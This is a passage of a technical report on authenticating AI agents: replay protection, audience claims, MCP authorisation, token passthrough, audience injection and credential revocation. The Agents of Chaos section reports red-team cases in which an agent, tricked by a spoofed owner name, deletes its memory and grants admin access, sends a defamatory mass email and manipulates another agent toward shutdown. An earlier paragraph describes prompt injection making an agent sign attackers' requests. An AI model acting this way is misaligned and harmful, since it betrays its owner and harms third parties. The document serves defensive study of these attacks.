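6. It looks for the nonce in its store of used ones. If the nonce is there, the shop refuses the request. Otherwise it saves the nonce and carries on.

The sender supplies the nonce here, which makes each request unique. The shop needs both the time window and the store of nonces. Without the store, a thief could resend the request within the one-minute window. The window lets the shop discard old nonces instead of keeping them all forever, so a shop that receives a thousand requests a second needs to remember about 60,000 nonces, plus a few more to allow for clocks that disagree.

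The shop should save a nonce only after verifying the message's signature, or an attacker could fill its storage with nonces from invalid messages. It should also look up and save the nonce in one indivisible operation. Otherwise, two copies of a message that arrive at the same time could both pass the check before the nonce is saved.

A gateway can decrypt a signed request, add headers and encrypt it again without breaking the signature. The payments agent can then check for itself what the customer's agent signed. If the gateway rewrites something the signature covers, such as the path, the check fails, so the two companies have to agree beforehand on what to sign.

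The standard leaves that agreement, and the source of the keys, to each application. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), a draft that an Internet Engineering Task Force working group has taken up, proposes a way for websites to identify automated visitors. In the draft, a header gives the location of the visitor's keys. A shop can use this to find the domain that publishes a key, but it still has to know whose domain it is, just as with the key set of an Agent Card.

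In *OpenA2A Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)*, an individual draft, Fane (2026) proposes a live challenge instead. The receiver obtains 32 random bytes from an identity provider and asks the agent to sign them within five minutes. This shows that someone with the key is there now, but the signed bytes by themselves aren't tied to the refund. An agent can also describe itself as "claude" or "gpt", but the draft forbids receivers to use that label for security decisions because the signature does not verify it. The agent's short name contains only the first eight hexadecimal characters of a hash of its key. That allows about 4.3 billion combinations, few enough for an attacker to generate keys until one produces the same name, so a receiver has to compare the whole key, as the draft requires.

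| Attack on the refund request | Bearer token | DPoP | Signed message |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thief copies only the token | succeeds | fails | fails if the shop requires a signature from the key tied to the token |
| A thief resends the whole request | succeeds until the token expires | fails if the shop stores identifiers | fails if the shop stores nonces |
| A gateway changes the amount | succeeds | succeeds | fails if the signature covers a hash of the body |
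| A thief has the token and the private key | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| An attacker controls the running agent | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |

### Shared credentials and hijacked agents

A signature identifies a key, but the shop cannot tell from the signature how many parties hold that key. If the assistant company gives all its agents the same key, a signed request shows only that one of them, or someone who has stolen the key, sent it.

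People create the same problem when they let an agent use their own passwords and tokens. The agent then has no separate identity for a service to check, so the service logs everything the agent does as the customer's activity and can't block the agent without locking out the customer too. This can happen without anyone choosing it. Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, note that OpenClaw, an open-source program for running a personal agent, has access by default to all the files, credentials and services on the owner's machine. Fisher and Galluzzo (2026), in *Back to the Future*, a blog post for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, argue that agents need a strong identity foundation.

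Separate keys in secure hardware would solve the sharing problem, but an attacker who controls the agent can still get the hardware to sign, as with Agent Cards. If a language model drives the agent, the attacker may not need to run any code. The attacker can put instructions in a document or email that the agent reads, and if the agent follows them, it will sign and send the attacker's request as it would any other.

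### MCP servers that do not ask

Much deployed software never checks who is calling, so it does not reach these problems. Articles often put the number of MCP servers without authentication at about 2,000. Gentyala (2026), for example, cites research by the security company Knostic that found 1,862 "unauthenticated" servers.

The original scan supports a narrower claim. Goldberg's *Exposing the Unseen* reports that Knostic used Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected machines, to find 1,862 MCP servers on the public internet. The team checked 119 by hand, about 6 per cent, and all 119 listed their tools without requiring authentication. Nobody reported testing the other 1,743 this way.

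The perfect score is also less surprising given how the scan found servers. According to Goldberg, it mapped servers that answered an opening request without authentication, so it would tend to miss servers that demand a credential from the start. It also could not reach servers on private networks. The result is therefore weak evidence of what share of all MCP servers lack authentication. Knostic also never called any of the tools, because this might have cost the owners money or changed their data. Some of the servers may have shown their tool list to everyone but still required a credential to run anything.

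Every one of 119 servers run by strangers described its tools to anyone who asked, which is a poor sign. Censys, a company that maps internet-connected machines, explains in *MCP Servers on the Internet* that the Model Context Protocol (MCP) does not require authentication and that its designers generally meant the servers to run locally or inside a trusted network. A later Censys scan found 12,520 exposed servers at 8,758 addresses, according to Backlist's *Censys found 12,520 exposed MCP servers* (2026).

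### One secret for every customer

ServiceNow sells software that large organisations use to run internal services such as IT support. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found that an outsider who knew a user's email address could impersonate that user on an affected ServiceNow system, even if the user was an administrator. AppOmni's *Agentic AI security vulnerability* traces the flaw to connections that ServiceNow had added to let outside agents communicate with its own.

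The connections authenticated the calling program with a fixed secret, but ServiceNow had shipped the same secret to every customer, so knowing it didn't identify the caller. They then accepted an email address in the request as proof of which user was calling, without a password or a second factor. This is hardly better than trusting a name in the message text. AppOmni's researcher showed that an attacker could use the impersonated user's identity to make one of ServiceNow's agents create a new administrator account.

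ServiceNow fixed the systems it hosts within a week of the report. MITRE's public record of the flaw, *CVE-2025-12420*, appeared on 12 January 2026 and rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10. ServiceNow said it had seen no active exploitation, according to eSecurity Planet's *ServiceNow AI Flaw Allows Unauthenticated User Impersonation*.

### A million and a half keys at Moltbook

Moltbook is a social network where AI agents post and comment. On 31 January 2026, the security company Wiz told Moltbook's operator that anyone on the internet could read and change the site's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the database contained 1.5 million authentication tokens, one for each registered agent. These were bearer tokens, so anyone who had one could post and send messages as that agent. The operator fixed the last of the vulnerabilities early the next morning.

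If Moltbook had used proof of possession, it could have stored only the agents' public keys, and a thief who read them could not have signed anything. But this would not have fixed the other half of the flaw, which let Wiz alter existing posts directly in the database without any agent's token. Readers could have detected the change only if the agents had signed their posts and the readers had checked the signatures.

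The database also showed how little an account reveals about who is behind it. About 17,000 people owned the 1.5 million agents, an average of roughly 88 each, and Moltbook had no way of checking whether an "agent" was an AI at all. "The revolutionary AI social network was largely humans operating fleets of bots," Gal Nagli of Wiz wrote, as Fortune (2026) reported. Signatures would not have settled whether an agent was an AI, because a person can also sign posts with a script. Some agents had sent each other working keys for OpenAI's services in private messages, so the Moltbook leak also exposed OpenAI accounts.

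### Do language models check who is writing?

Some agents receive messages through chat or email, and the language model itself has to work out who is writing. Shapira and colleagues tested how well this works by giving a group of OpenClaw agents their own email accounts, access to the chat service Discord, lasting memory and the ability to run commands. For two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them misbehave.

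One of the agents, Ash, ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and belonged to a researcher named Chris. Another researcher asked Ash for sensitive information several times, and Ash refused and referred them to Chris. The second researcher then changed their Discord display name to "Chris" and tried again in the same channel. Ash noticed that the account's user ID, which Discord keeps constant, matched the one from the earlier requests, and refused again.

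The researcher then opened a new private channel under the same false name. Ash could not access the earlier conversation from there, and it accepted the researcher as its owner because of the display name and the tone of the messages. On the researcher's instructions, it deleted the files that held its memory and settings, changed its own name and handed over administrative access. After the two weeks, a researcher used the same trick to get Ash to send everyone on its mailing list a defamatory warning about an invented person.

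Discord's user number was a good credential in both channels, but only in the first had Ash already seen a number to compare it with. In the second, Ash was like a client that receives a signed card but has no stored key. Shapira and colleagues suggest writing the owner's number into the agent's permanent instructions, though they note that this only works on Discord. It would probably be safer still to have ordinary software compare the numbers before the model sees the message, because the result wouldn't depend on how much the visitor sounds like Chris.

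The study shows that this failure can happen, but not how often. Shapira and colleagues say they did not set out to estimate failure rates, and the spoofing case involves one agent and one model. The experiment also included agents running on Claude Opus 4.6, but the report does not describe anyone trying the same trick on them. Those agents carried out most requests from people who openly were not their owner, so better identification alone would have changed little.

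Ash also got into trouble even though every message it sent was authentic. A researcher persuaded it to help write a "constitution" for the Discord server and to save a link to the document in its memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added a "security test day" on which Ash was to try to make other agents shut down. Ash then sent another agent, Flux, a manipulative email to try to make it shut down. If Flux had checked the sender by any of the methods above, it would have correctly found that the email came from Ash.

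## Was the credential issued for this receiver?

Suppose the customer's agent also wants to know where the parcel is. At 10:01 it asks a parcel company's shipping agent and attaches a bearer token from the assistant company. This token is the same as the refund token except for one line:

```
"aud": "https://track.parcels.example"
```

A dishonest employee of the parcel company copies the token. The employee didn't have to break into anything, because the customer's agent handed the token over on purpose. At 10:04 the employee sends it to the shop's payments agent with a request to refund order 81 to a different bank account. The signature is valid, the issuer is on the shop's list, the token has six minutes left, and its subject is the customer's agent. The payments agent can tell that the issuer meant the token for someone else only by checking the audience claim.

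Because of that claim, section 4.1.3 of the JWT standard, RFC 7519, requires the payments agent to reject the token. The claim can hold one name or a list, and a single match is enough to pass the check. The standard lets each application decide how to interpret the names, so the shop and the issuer have to agree on whether a name stands for one agent or for the whole company.

### Missing, broad and shared audiences

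Every receiver that trusts the issuer will accept a token without an audience claim, unless the receiver requires the claim. Requiring it means turning away customers whose issuer leaves it out. Red Hat's *"aud" claim is required in APIcast JWT validation* is a request to change a gateway that required the claim. The gateway refused tokens from Amazon's login service, Cognito, and the person who filed the request objected that the standard makes the claim optional. The request was resolved as "Can't Do". The claim is optional under the standard, but requiring it is safer.

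An audience can also be too broad. If the shop's catalogue agent and payments agent both accept tokens issued for `https://shop.example`, someone who copies a token from the catalogue agent can use it to request refunds from the payments agent, and the audience check will pass. The same thing can happen between unrelated businesses when a hosting company runs their agents at one web address. In *Resource Indicators for OAuth 2.0*, Campbell, Bradley and Tschofenig advise including the part of the address that identifies the business, such as `/shop` at the end.

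A token that lists several audiences has a similar weakness. If a bearer token names both the parcel company and the shop, either one can use it at the other. Campbell and colleagues note that a token requested for several services also effectively carries every requested permission at every service. A customer who wanted "track" at the parcel company and "refund" at the shop would get both permissions at both places, unless the issuer trimmed them. Campbell and colleagues encourage clients to name one target per token.

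### An older rule about names

Abadi and Needham (1996), in *Prudent Engineering Practice for Cryptographic Protocols*, describe the same problem in a 1981 protocol by Denning and Sacco. In that protocol, A signs a new encryption key and the time, then encrypts the result for B. The signed part does not name B, so B can remove the outer encryption, re-encrypt the signed part for C, and pass as A until the timestamp is too old. The parcel company's employee did essentially the same thing with the token. The fix is to put both names, A and B, inside the signed part.

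Abadi and Needham found the same kind of mistake in several other designs, including an early version of SSL, the predecessor of TLS. Their third principle is that a message should name any participant whose identity affects its meaning.

They had published a first version of these principles in 1994. In *An attack on the Needham-Schroeder public-key authentication protocol*, Lowe (1995) found another example in a protocol that Needham had co-designed in 1978. Two parties use it to convince each other of their identities, which takes three messages if each already has the other's public key. Below, {...}B means that only B can decrypt the contents, and Na and Nb are random numbers that A and B generate for this one conversation.

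```
1.  A -> B:  {Na, A}B
2.  B -> A:  {Na, Nb}A
3.  A -> B:  {Nb}B
```

Only B can read message 1, so when Na comes back, A concludes that B is there. Only A can read message 2, so when Nb comes back, B concludes that it is talking to A.

The attack begins when A starts an ordinary conversation with I, a legitimate but dishonest user of the network. I then contacts B, pretending to be A.

```
1.  A -> I:            {Na, A}I
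2.  I (as A) -> B:     {Na, A}B
3.  B -> A, but I
    intercepts it:     {Na, Nb}A
4.  I -> A:            {Na, Nb}A
5.  A -> I:            {Nb}I
6.  I (as A) -> B:     {Nb}B
```

The intruder, I, cannot read B's reply, so it forwards the reply to A unchanged. A is waiting for a message of this form from I, so it decrypts the reply and sends Nb back to I, who passes it to B. B now believes A has opened a conversation with it. In Lowe's example, B is a bank, and I asks it to transfer £1000 out of A's account.

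B was right that A had decrypted its message. Its mistake was to conclude that A meant to talk to B. Lowe's fix adds one name to B's reply:

```
B -> A:  {B, Na, Nb}A
```

If I forwards this version, A sees B's name where it expected I's and stops. Lowe presented the fix as an instance of Abadi and Needham's principle. The missing name here is the sender's, whereas an audience claim names the recipient, so Denning and Sacco's protocol is the closer precedent.

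### How MCP ties a token to one server

MCP applies the naming rule to tokens. In OAuth, the authorisation server is the party that issues tokens. Suppose the payments agent is an MCP server. Under the 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Authorization*, a client gets access as follows.

1. The client sends a request without a token. The payments agent refuses it and gives the address of a file about itself.
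2. The client reads in that file which authorisation server issues tokens for the payments agent.
3. The client asks that authorisation server for a token and names the target in a "resource" parameter, here `https://payments.shop.example`. It does so once when it asks for the user's approval and again when it collects the token.
4. The authorisation server issues a token restricted to that target.
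5. The client sends the token with every request.
6. The payments agent checks that the token is meant for it, and refuses any other.

Each step relies on the others. If the client doesn't name a target, the authorisation server has to use a default or issue a token that isn't restricted to any service. If the payments agent skips its check, it will still accept a token restricted to the parcel company and issue a refund.

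The names also have to match. *Authorization* accepts an address with or without a slash at the end, but recommends leaving the slash off because a plain text comparison would treat the two forms as different names. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) lists audience mismatches among the faults developers report. In one project, a claim mismatch made token validation fail and blocked requests.

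### When the authorisation server ignores the target

The fourth step is the least certain, because neither the client nor the payments agent controls it. According to Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations*, resource indicators bind a token to its audience only "when the Authorization Server supports the capability". Clients must send the resource indicator whether or not the server supports it. Campbell and colleagues only recommend that the authorisation server restrict the token's audience, and they allow it to use a more general name than the one the client gave.

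If the authorisation server ignores the parameter, a strict MCP server has to refuse the resulting tokens unless it can confirm another way that they were issued for it. Legitimate customers then lose access, and the quickest way to restore it is to turn off the check.

The client is in a worse position because it may not notice that a token isn't limited to the service it named. *OAuth 2.0 Resource Parameter in Access Token Response* (McGuinness, Hanson and Skokan, 2026) gives an example in which an attacker sets up a service at `https://api.example.net/data`. The service's public file names a reputable authorisation server that is unconnected to the attacker and ignores the resource parameter. A client discovers the service and asks that server for a token, correctly giving the attacker's address as the resource. The user trusts the server and approves the request. The client then sends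 the token to the attacker, who uses it at an honest service that accepts tokens from the same authorisation server with the same permissions.

If the authorisation server had restricted the token, the token would have named the attacker's own address, and the honest service would have rejected it. The client can't reliably check for this restriction by reading the token, because OAuth treats a token's contents as opaque to the client, and the audience might be an internal label such as `urn:example:api`, which an outsider can't interpret. McGuinness and colleagues propose that the authorisation server's reply include the resource the token is valid for, so that the client can compare it with the one it requested. Their draft is an individual proposal and helps only if authorisation servers adopt it, but a missing confirmation would at least give the client a reason for suspicion.

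All of this applies only to MCP servers that use the scheme, and authorisation in MCP is optional. A server that runs on the user's own machine and communicates through standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment instead. *Exposed by Design* (2026) reports an audit of 414 internet-facing MCP servers, of which 380 (91.8 per cent) lacked OAuth. Most of the servers either required no token or accepted a fixed one, and some of the fixed tokens were predictable or even empty. A fixed token normally has no audience claim, so a server that accepts one has no audience value to compare.

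### Why a server must not pass the token on

To complete the refund, the payments agent has to instruct a payment processor, which is another company with its own interface. The easiest way is to forward the token it received from the customer's agent. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) calls this "token passthrough" and forbids it, as its *Security Best Practices* (2025) already did. The payments agent must instead use a separate token from the processor's own authorisation server.

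A forwarded token should not work if everyone checks audiences properly:

| Audience in the token | At the payments agent | At the processor |
|---|---|---|
| payments agent only | passes | fails |
| processor only | fails | passes |
| both | passes | passes |

Forwarding therefore succeeds only if one of the two companies skips its check or the token names both. When the token names both, every check passes, but each company can use the customer's token at the other, so the ban is still useful.

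The current version of Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists several kinds of damage from forwarding tokens. The processor may log requests under the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate. A thief with a stolen processor token can use the payments agent as a relay. The processor may also assume that the payments agent has already checked the token, which can make one of the two a confused deputy, a program that uses its authority for someone who lacks it.

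The blogger peteski22 (2025), in *MCP's Identity Crisis*, objected that the June 2025 revision banned passthrough without providing a standard way to authenticate to the service behind the server, so even official implementations couldn't follow the advice. The July 2026 revision says the server may act as an OAuth client of that service. Developers now know what to build, but each still has to run a second authorisation process alongside the first.

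Many developers face this problem. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) examined 119 servers that use OAuth and found that 68 per cent of them delegate authorisation to another service. (These are not the 119 servers that Knostic checked by hand.) This figure does not measure how often servers forward tokens.

### Audience injection

An audience check also assumes that whoever wrote the audience wrote the right one. Pedram Hosseyni, Ralf Küsters and Tim Würtele of the University of Stuttgart found a way to make an honest client sign a statement with the wrong audience. According to IETF's *JWT Client Auth Updates* (2026), the OAuth working group learned of the problem in January 2025. (University of Stuttgart's *Audience Injection* (2026), a press release, dates the discovery to the summer of that year, which must be too late.)

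The attack concerns the credential a client uses to identify itself to an authorisation server. Instead of sending a password, the client signs a short JWT that contains its client ID and, as the audience, the authorisation server. Many standards allow or encourage the client to identify the authorisation server by its token endpoint, the address where clients collect tokens. Each authorisation server publishes that address itself, and an attacker's can publish somebody else's:

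```
"issuer":         "https://attacker.com",
"token_endpoint": "https://honest.com/token"
```

Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues (2026), in *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice*, describe the steps.

1. The client registers with the honest authorisation server and receives a client ID, which is not secret.
2. The client also registers with the attacker's, which assigns it the same ID.
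3. The client wants to do something at the attacker's server other than collect a token, such as cancel one. To identify itself, it signs a JWT with `https://honest.com/token` as the audience and sends it to the attacker.
4. The attacker presents the JWT to the honest server, which finds its own address in the audience and a valid signature from a client it knows.

The attacker can now obtain tokens in the client's name. Proof of possession does not prevent this, because the attacker is posing as the client when the honest server issues the token and can bind the token to its own key.

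The attack works only if the client uses the same key pair with both servers and identifies itself to the attacker somewhere other than the token endpoint. If the client requested a token, it would send the JWT to the published address, which belongs to the honest server, and the attacker would never receive it.

The honest server cannot detect the attack by examining the JWT, because the client could have sent it the same JWT for a legitimate reason. The client therefore has to prevent it. Würtele and colleagues recommend that the client validate the authorisation server's issuer identifier and use it as the only audience. In the example this is `https://attacker.com`, which the honest server would reject. The client must not list other audiences, because a receiver accepts the JWT if any one of them matches. Some existing authorisation servers accept only their token endpoint as the audience.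 For those, the best alternative is for the client to use a separate key pair with each server.

The flaw affected widely used standards, including OpenID Connect, which people use to log in with Google, Apple or Microsoft accounts, and FAPI 2.0, which protects banking and health data. The University of Stuttgart names Norway's national health platform, Norsk Helsenett, as one system that had been vulnerable. The OpenID Foundation's *Notice of a Security Vulnerability* reports that some affected groups of organisations have updated their systems. An agent that discovers new authorisation servers as it works probably runs a higher risk than an app with two fixed partners, which is unlikely to deal with a malicious server.

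MCP guards against a related confusion, in which a client sends one authorisation server's secret code to another. The client records which authorisation server it chose before asking for the user's approval. The reply should name that server, and the client must compare that name with its record before sending the code anywhere. MCP does not yet require the reply to include the name, so the client carries on if the name is missing and the authorisation server never advertised that it would include it. A future revision is expected to make the name compulsory.

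### Should agent credentials always name an audience?

Some designers leave the audience out on purpose. In *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, Rodriguez (2026) proposes names for agents, beginning with `agent://`, that stay the same when an agent moves to another host. The organisation behind an agent signs an attestation, a token that states the agent's name and what it can do. Its audience claim is optional. A receiver must match the claim exactly if it is present, but any receiver may accept an attestation without one.

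Rodriguez recommends naming an audience in attestations for financial approvals, contracts and sensitive data, and leaving it out for public services, discovery and low-risk operations so that the attestation works with as many parties as possible. An agent with several important partners can hold a separate attestation for each. If a programmer forgets to specify the receiver in the checking software, the software rejects any attestation that names an audience.

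The argument for leaving the audience out is convincing for discovery. An agent publishes its attestation in a directory for strangers to read, and the issuer can't list them in advance. Like a signed Agent Card, the attestation is a public description, and copying it does little harm as long as nobody treats it as proof of who is sending a message.

But receivers also use the attestation to decide whether an agent may carry out an operation, and the argument is much weaker for that use. The attestation does not contain a key belonging to the agent, and none of Rodriguez's nine checks requires the presenter to prove that it holds one. Anyone who receives an attestation without an audience can therefore present it elsewhere and pose as the agent. The attestation in Rodriguez's example lasts 30 days, compared with ten minutes for the refund token.

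The issuer also decides whether to name an audience, but it is the wrong party to do so because the shop loses the money if somebody misuses the attestation. A payments agent that followed the nine checks exactly would accept an attestation without an audience for a refund of any size, even though Rodriguez advises against issuing one for such a purpose. The shop can solve this by having the payments agent refuse any request to move money unless the credential names that agent as its audience. The payments agent can apply this rule without contacting anyone, but the shop will have to turn away agents whose issuers won't name the payments agent.

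### The right receiver and the wrong request

A token can have the correct audience but not authorize the request it arrives with. Campbell and colleagues distinguish where a client will use a token from the access it requests, which OAuth calls the scope. The assistant company might issue a token for `https://payments.shop.example` only so that the customer's agent can look up the status of a refund. The audience would be correct, but the token would give the payments agent no grounds for paying out $120. MCP uses different error codes for the two failures, 401 for an invalid token and 403 for a valid token with too little permission.

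Nor does a correct audience show who is presenting the token, or whether the issuer has withdrawn it.

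## Has the credential been withdrawn?

If the customer dismisses the agent at 10:02, the refund token still looks the same to the payments agent at 10:04. The issuer can sign a statement that cancels the token, but that statement has to reach the shop separately, because the sender chooses what to attach to the token, and a dismissed agent or a thief will leave the cancellation out. Including a claim such as "not revoked" in the token wouldn't help, because a claim that was true at 10:00 would still be there at 10:04.

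### Letting tokens run out

The simplest remedy is to let the token expire. If nobody checks for revocation, a revoked token works until it expires, and the number of calls it lets through is the agent's call rate multiplied by the time left. If an agent makes 10 calls a minute with a 60-minute token and the issuer revokes it halfway through, receivers accept another 300 calls. With a 5-minute token, they accept at most 50.

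| Token lifetime | Most calls accepted after revocation | Average | Renewals per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 600 | 300 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 100 | 50 | 6 |
| 5 minutes | 50 | 25 | 12 |
| 1 minute | 10 | 5 | 60 |

(The average assumes that revocation is equally likely at any moment of the token's life.)

A company with 1,000 agents would send the issuer 12,000 renewal requests an hour with 5-minute tokens, compared with 1,000 with 60-minute tokens. The shorter tokens also make the agents depend more heavily on the issuer being up. If each agent renews only when its token expires, a ten-minute outage interrupts about one in six agents with 60-minute tokens, but every agent with a 5-minute token.

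The refund token lasts ten minutes, so revoking it at 10:02 leaves eight minutes before it expires, enough for 80 calls at the same rate. A receiver that allows two minutes for clock differences would accept 100 calls.

These limits hold only if the issuer also stops renewing the credential. OAuth clients often renew with a refresh token, a longer-lived credential that the client shows only to the issuer. If the assistant company cancels the short-lived token but not the refresh token, the dismissed agent can use the refresh token to get another short-lived one.

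In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) uses the same multiplication to argue that credential lifetimes designed for people are too long for agents. Someone clicking once a second gets 60 requests through in the last minute of a revoked session, while a program making 100 calls a second gets 6,000. Parakhin proposes limiting the number of uses instead. A token limited to 50 calls can let through at most 50 after revocation, however fast the agent works. The agent then has to contact the issuer once every 50 calls, which adds a round trip to 2 per cent of calls, or 10 per cent if the limit is 10.

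In Parakhin's simulation of a fast agent, expiry let through 6,000 calls, a periodic check 2,400, immediate notice (which took a little time to arrive) 500, and the use limit 50. The simulator applies the same rules as the formulas, so the close match between their results mostly confirms that the code is right. A second scenario, with slower agents that passed authority down a chain, is more informative. The use limit let through 32 calls on average, slightly more than expiry (30) and about twice as many as immediate notice (15).

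Somebody also has to count the uses. In the simulation each agent keeps its own count, but a hijacked agent would have no reason to count honestly, so the shop would have to do it. If the shop runs several servers, they would need to share the total. Parakhin also acknowledges that a hijacked agent could use its remaining calls on whatever does the most damage; fifty refunds of $120, for example, would total $6,000.

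### Asking the issuer or downloading a list

The payments agent can also ask the issuer about the token through token introspection, which *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardised. The receiver sends the token to an address run by the issuer and gets back a description of it, including whether it is currently active. Each issuer defines "active" for itself, but it commonly means that the issuer created the token, that the token has not expired or been revoked, and that it is valid at the receiver making the query.

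If the shop asks the issuer about the credential on every call, it catches the dismissed agent on its next call. But an agent making 10 calls a minute then causes 600 queries an hour. Each query delays the request and shows the issuer where and when its customers' agents are active. The shop can save an answer and reuse it for a minute, which reduces the delay but could let through up to ten calls on an outdated answer.

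Certificates have an equivalent, the Online Certificate Status Protocol. An older method is the revocation list, a signed list of withdrawn certificates that the authority publishes periodically. The receiver downloads the list and checks each certificate on its own machine, so it doesn't have to query the authority for every request. However, it learns of a new withdrawal only from the next list.

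A newer kind of list is more compact. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, describe a standard that was awaiting publication by the Internet Engineering Task Force in November 2026. It covers signed tokens like the one in the refund example, as well as other formats such as mobile driving licences. The issuer gives each token a position in a long row of bits and writes the position and the list's address into the token:

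```
"status": {
  "status_list": {
    "idx": 5512,
    "uri": "https://assistant.example/status/1"
  }
}
```

If bit 5512 is 0, the token has not been revoked. To revoke it, the issuer changes the bit to 1 and signs the list again. A list for a million tokens is 125,000 bytes before compression. The receiver downloads all of it, so the issuer can't tell which token the receiver is looking up. An attacker can't redirect the receiver to a different list, because the token's signature covers the list's address.

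The list is itself a signed file, though, and it has the same weakness as the token. A receiver with this morning's copy can't tell from it whether the issuer has since published another. The list therefore needs its own expiry time, and a shorter one again means fresher information but more frequent downloads. If the shop downloads the list every five minutes, a revoked token works for up to five minutes, much as it would if the token itself had a five-minute expiry, but one download covers a million tokens.

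### Waiting for a message

In the methods above, the receiver keeps asking even though the answer rarely changes. The issuer could instead notify the receiver when something changes. The OpenID Foundation has two specifications for this. The Shared Signals Framework defines how one organisation sends security events to another, and the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP) defines particular events, such as the end of a login session. The sender can push each event to the receiver's address, or the receiver can collect waiting events at intervals (polling).

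Each event is a signed token, and the receiver has to check its signature, issuer and audience as it would for any other token. Otherwise anyone could shut out the shop's customers by sending the shop fake revocations.

Pushing requires little traffic and is usually fast, since the issuer sends each subscriber one message per withdrawal. But the issuer has to know who the subscribers are, so a shop that accepts the assistant company's tokens without signing up for its events won't be notified of withdrawals. Even a subscriber that receives no message can't tell whether nothing has been revoked or a message has gone missing.

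*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) points out that the standard for revoking OAuth tokens already allows for some servers learning of a revocation later than others. The paper examines what happens when the message arrives but the revocation still has no effect.

### When the message arrives and nothing changes

A large company rarely has one program that both receives revocations and refuses requests. It may have a few servers that receive security events and many gateways that store permissions and decide on individual calls. Liu and colleagues divide the path between them into six stages:

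| Stage | What has happened |
|---|---|
| C0 | The issuer has recorded the revocation |
| C1 | The sending system has queued a signed event |
| C2 | The receiving server has acknowledged the event |
| C3 | The receiving server has verified the event and saved it |
| C4 | Every gateway concerned has stored the refusal and returned a receipt |
| C5 | No forbidden effect has occurred through any of those gateways during a set period |

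They call a revocation complete only when the issuer has recorded it, every gateway has reached C4, and C5 holds for every gateway. An "effect" is a real change, such as a new file or database entry, which they measure at the file system or database instead of relying on the gateway's own report.

They then prove that nobody who sees only stages C0 to C3 can tell whether a revocation is complete. Suppose two runs have identical records up to C3. In the first, every gateway stores the refusal and denies all later calls. In the second, the receiving server fails to pass the event to one gateway, which keeps using its old permission and lets a call through. An observer who sees only the first four stages must give both runs the same verdict. "Complete" would be wrong for the second run, and any other verdict would fail to recognise that the revocation was complete in the first. To tell the runs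 apart, the observer needs evidence from C4 and C5 or an extra assumption, such as that gateways refuse everything when they lose contact. The issuer's own delivery log is therefore not enough to show that a revocation is complete.

To test this on real machines, Liu and colleagues set up 16 hosts in Amazon's cloud. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent signed revocations to two receiving servers, A and B, each responsible for four gateways. In each round a session ended, Keycloak announced it, and a test program then tried 225 calls that would each write a file or a database row. Each round had three phases:

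1. With everything working, the gateways denied all 225 calls.
2. A firewall rule on server B blocked its connection to its own four gateways and nothing else. Server B acknowledged the revocation and saved it. Its gateways still admitted 112 of the 225 calls, and all 112 took effect.
3. After the researchers removed the rule, server B's gateways stored the refusal and sent receipts. All 225 calls failed again.

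All thirty rounds gave the same numbers, as did thirty more on a second, separately built set of 16 machines. The result was again 112 with a different policy engine and a different way of blocking the connection.

The repetition is unsurprising because the share (49.78 per cent) follows from the design. The researchers built the fault in and assigned exactly 112 of the calls to server B's gateways before they started. The test shows that the gap exists and that the delivery records look healthy while it is open. It doesn't show how common the gap is, and Liu and colleagues warn against reading the figure as an incident rate.

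Keycloak had received an acknowledgement, so it correctly recorded the event as delivered. In another test, a server that polled for events received its revocation, and both gateways then refused every call. But adding polling as a second delivery route would not necessarily have repaired this failure, because an event that a server has already acknowledged by push is no longer waiting to be collected. Something has to detect that the gateway receipts are missing and start a new attempt.

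In those tests, a script replayed a fixed set of calls. Liu and colleagues also tested a live agent, which could react to a refusal. They ran an existing agent from MCPMark, a set of test tasks for agents that use MCP tools, on GPT-4.1 mini and gave it ten tasks involving files and databases. They revoked the agent's session after its first tool call, before it saw the result. When the revocation reached the gateways, the agent made 31 more calls over 20 runs, and the gateways denied them all. When the revocation reached only the receiving server, the agent made 344 more calls over 20 runs. All of them went through, causing 145 changes to files and databases.

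The two totals reflect different behaviour as well as different rules, because an agent that meets a refusal tends to stop trying. In 5 of the 40 runs with a revocation, the agent made no further calls. It also completed the task in only 4 of all 60 runs, including the 20 without a revocation. Still, a revoked agent that carried on as normal made 145 real changes while every record up to C3 was in order.

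Liu and colleagues wrote a monitoring program that reports a revocation as complete, partial, undetermined or violated, and keeps reporting a violation even if the missing receipt turns up later. They tested it on eight cases, only one of which was a complete revocation. A rule that stopped at C3 wrongly declared the other seven complete. A rule that stopped at C4 was wrong about five cases, and the full monitor was wrong about none. The researchers wrote the cases themselves, so the test checks the program's logic more than its usefulness. A "complete" verdict covers only the gateways on the monitor's list, the calls it observed and the period it watched.

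The gap depends on one program receiving notice that a credential has been withdrawn and another acting on it. *Optional Traps* (2026) describes a gateway that did both jobs. It planted a bait credential, revoked the access of any agent that used it, and refused all 58 later requests from the three agents it caught. In the same experiments, a legitimate agent lost its access by mistake. It had the correct key in its instructions but instead used the bait, which it found on a debugging page.

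### When the receiver cannot find out

Suppose the payments agent tries to check the refund token at 10:04 and the issuer's server doesn't respond. The agent can accept the token anyway (fail open) or refuse it (fail closed).

An attacker can exploit either rule. If the shop fails open, a thief can still use a revoked token by blocking the status query, perhaps by flooding the issuer's server with traffic. If the shop fails closed, the same flood stops every honest customer of that issuer from getting a refund. Liu and colleagues modelled ten revocation methods on 1,000 simulated gateways and cut a fifth of the gateways off from the operator's messages. Gateways that queried the issuer on every call and failed closed lost 20 per cent of their legitimate service. With either plain pushed events or status lists, a fifth of the gateways received no notice of the revocation.

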